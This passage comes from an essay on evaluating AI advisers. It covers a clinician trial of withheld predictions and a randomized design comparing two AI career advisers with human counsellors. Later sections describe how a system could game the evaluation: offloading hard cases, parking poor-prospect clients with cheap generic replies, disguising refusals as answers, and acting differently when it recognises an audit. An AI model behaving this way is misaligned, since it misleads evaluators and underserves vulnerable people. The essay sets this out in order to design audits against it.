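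The clinicians handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, they had a model that estimated how likely each cause was. At random, 125 clinicians were assigned to see all of the model's predictions. The other 134 did not see the doubtful ones and got a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The results below cover only the conditions for which predictions were withheld.

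| | No AI | Doubtful prediction shown | Doubtful prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed the treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions led to fewer errors overall than showing them, because clinicians gave fewer unnecessary treatments. But they missed as many necessary treatments as when they saw wrong predictions, and significantly more than when they worked without AI. The seven-point gap in overall accuracy between the last column and the first was not statistically significant.

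The clinicians had confirmed that a withheld prediction gave no information about whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or may have concentrated on the conditions for which they could see a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had. These groups also differed in age and training, so experience may not explain the difference.

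An evaluator might use clinicians' success rate without AI as the success rate for cases the system declines. In this experiment, that would credit the system with 62 correct decisions for every 100 it declined, when clinicians made only 55. It would also leave out about 11 additional missed treatments for every 100 patients who needed treatment. The evaluator has to follow the declined cases, with the people who will take over in practice and the message they will see.

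The experiment used written cases, so clinicians had less reason to be careful than with a patient in front of them. They also had little training with the tool. No real system flags its own wrong predictions as accurately as the one in the experiment, so a real system would withhold more good predictions and show more bad ones.

### An evaluation for an AI adviser

Suppose a public employment service wants to compare two AI career advisers, again called A and B, with its own counsellors. It expects 12,000 newly unemployed people to ask for advice over six months and wants to know how many will be in work a year later. It could combine the designs in five steps:

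1. Employment office staff register each person who asks for advice, along with age, qualifications and work history, before either AI system receives anything.
2. A computer sorts people into those with good and poor job prospects, then randomly assigns a third of each group to A, a third to B and a third to a counsellor.
3. Twelve months after each assignment, the evaluator looks up in payroll tax records whether the person has a job.
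4. If an AI system hands someone to a counsellor, that person's outcome still counts for the system.
5. Reviewers examine a random sample of handovers and refusals, and a smaller sample of ordinary conversations.

| Step | What it blocks | What it costs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register first | Operators who filter out hard cases, and users who hold them back | Staff time and a register that the developers can't edit | People who dislike the possible advisers and never register |
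| Assign at random | Sending easy cases to a favoured system | Enough counsellors for a third of clients, and a worse adviser for some people | People in the counsellor group who use a chatbot at home |
| Use tax records | Treating silence as success, or losing track of failures | A year's wait and legal access to the records | Jobs that don't appear in the records, or advice to take any job at all |
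| Credit the fallback | Raising a score by handing over hard cases | Tracking people across several services | A system that hands everyone over and gets the counsellors' score |
| Audit declines | False reasons for declining, and refusals that look like answers | Reviewers' time | Records that the system wrote itself |

Suppose each group of 4,000 contains 2,400 people with good prospects and 1,600 with poor ones. A advises everyone, and 62% of those with good prospects and 25% of those with poor prospects find work. When counsellors advise them, the figures are 60% and 30%. B advises only the people with good prospects, 61% of whom find work, and hands the rest to counsellors.

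The table also includes a charge for counsellors' time. If a counsellor costs €300 per person and the service would pay €20,000 for one more person in work, the charge is equivalent to 0.015 successes for each person a counsellor sees.

| | In work, among people it advised itself | In work, among all 4,000 | All 4,000, after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 47.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| System B | 61.0% | 48.6% | 48.0% |
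| Counsellors | 48.0% | 48.0% | 46.5% |

B's apparent lead of almost 14 points over A shrinks to 1.4 when the results include everyone. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 2.2 points, so the trial can't show which system is better. Showing that would take about 20,000 people in each group, by the formula given earlier. The trial can still show that the three services get fairly similar results. That matters to a public service because counselling everyone costs €1.2 million and B's handovers cost €480,000.

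Auditors could then ask whether B needed to hand over so many people. If they judged 50 out of 250 sampled handovers unnecessary, that would suggest about 320 unnecessary handovers in total, or €96,000 of counsellors' time. The charge already covers this expense, so deducting it from B's score again would penalise B twice. The finding would be more useful to B's developer, or to the official negotiating B's contract. Returning a few of these people to B, chosen at random, would show how well it could have advised them.

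The audit should include ordinary conversations because an AI system can decline a case without appearing to. If B tells someone to "consult a qualified careers professional" and suggests nothing else, its log may record an answer even though nobody has taken over the case. Reviewers should count this reply as a refusal. B's score includes the person's outcome whether the reply is counted as a refusal or an answer.

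The hardest problem to prevent is probably people in the counsellor group using AI on their own. METR found it difficult to get developers to work without AI even when it paid them, and an employment office can't check what people do at home. If many of them use a public chatbot, A and B will seem to add less than they would for people with no access to AI. The comparison then measures what an official AI adviser adds to the help people already have. The employment service may need that figure, but it would be a poor estimate of the effect of AI advice in general.

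### Consent, safety and delay

People should know that a lottery will choose their adviser and be able to refuse. Asking them before the draw is best, because refusals then affect all three groups equally. The result covers only people who agreed, though, and they may differ from the rest. In METR's trial, the developers who refused were probably those who expected the most from AI. Here, people who distrust AI or badly need a human to talk to might refuse. The office can at least report how many refused and how their ages and work histories compare with those of the people who agreed.

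Someone who agrees should also be able to switch later, without giving a reason, and would still count for the original adviser.

A more serious objection is that bad advice can do harm that a later correction won't undo. Before the draw, staff at the register can use written criteria to send anyone in crisis straight to a counsellor. Every conversation should also offer a way to reach a person. An outside committee could stop the trial if one group were doing clearly worse. But a trial of this size can't rule out rare disasters. If an AI adviser seriously harmed one person in 4,000, the trial would have about a 37% chance of seeing no case among the adviser's 4,000 clients. The service would need to look for near misses as well as bad outcomes, as California did when it acted on freeway incidents in which nobody crashed.

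With six months of intake and a year of follow-up, the results arrive 18 months after the trial begins. By then, both developers may have replaced their models several times, and a developer could reasonably say that the score is for a product it no longer sells.

The service would do better to let the developers update their systems, record which version each person used, and treat the score as a judgement of the developer's whole service, including how well it manages updates. Requiring the systems to stay unchanged would give thousands of people outdated advice. A small permanent lottery, covering perhaps a tenth of new clients, would produce a new result every month, though each result would describe advice given a year earlier.

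Employment after three months would give an earlier answer, but a system can improve that figure by pushing people into the first available job, and some of those jobs won't last. The evaluator should use the early figure only after checking, on previous clients, that the adviser with the better result at three months usually has the better result at twelve. The evaluator would need to repeat this check after major updates, particularly if a developer had started to train its system on the early figure.

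### Low-effort answers and recognised audits

An AI system can park a case as easily as a job-placement firm can. Computing costs money, so a developer could save by sending people with poor prospects to a smaller, cheaper model or by having the system give them a short, generic reply. This may be profitable even when the evaluation counts every client. Suppose the developer earns €50 for each person in work, and careful advice costs €2 more per person than a generic reply. If careful advice raises the chance of a job by ten percentage points for people with good prospects and by two points for the rest, it brings in an average of €5 more per person in the first group and €1 more in the second. The €1 doesn't cover the extra €2 cost, so the developer makes more money by parking everyone in the second group.

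Paying more for hard cases would change this, as the Work Programme tried to do. With a fee of €150 for people with poor prospects, careful advice would earn an extra €3 per person, which is more than it costs. The payment groups have to match real differences in difficulty, and in the Work Programme they mostly did not.

The service can check directly for parking, the neglect of people with poor prospects, by requiring each developer to record which model answered and how much computing it used. A short reply isn't proof of neglect, since some people ask simple questions. But if people with poor prospects consistently get a cheaper model and do worse than similar people who saw a counsellor, the developer should have to explain why.

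An AI system might also behave differently when it recognises an audit. It might recognise invented clients, whose stories may be tidier than real ones, or a case that comes back after the system declined it. The audit in step five avoids this problem by sampling conversations after they have ended, so the system cannot tell during a conversation whether reviewers will read it.

A developer could still make a special effort throughout the trial by using its most expensive model. A permanent lottery makes this harder because the trial never ends, so the developer can't wait until afterwards to cut costs. The lottery has to run in every office and use the same registration process as all other requests. Otherwise, the developer could give better service wherever it knows the evaluator is measuring results.
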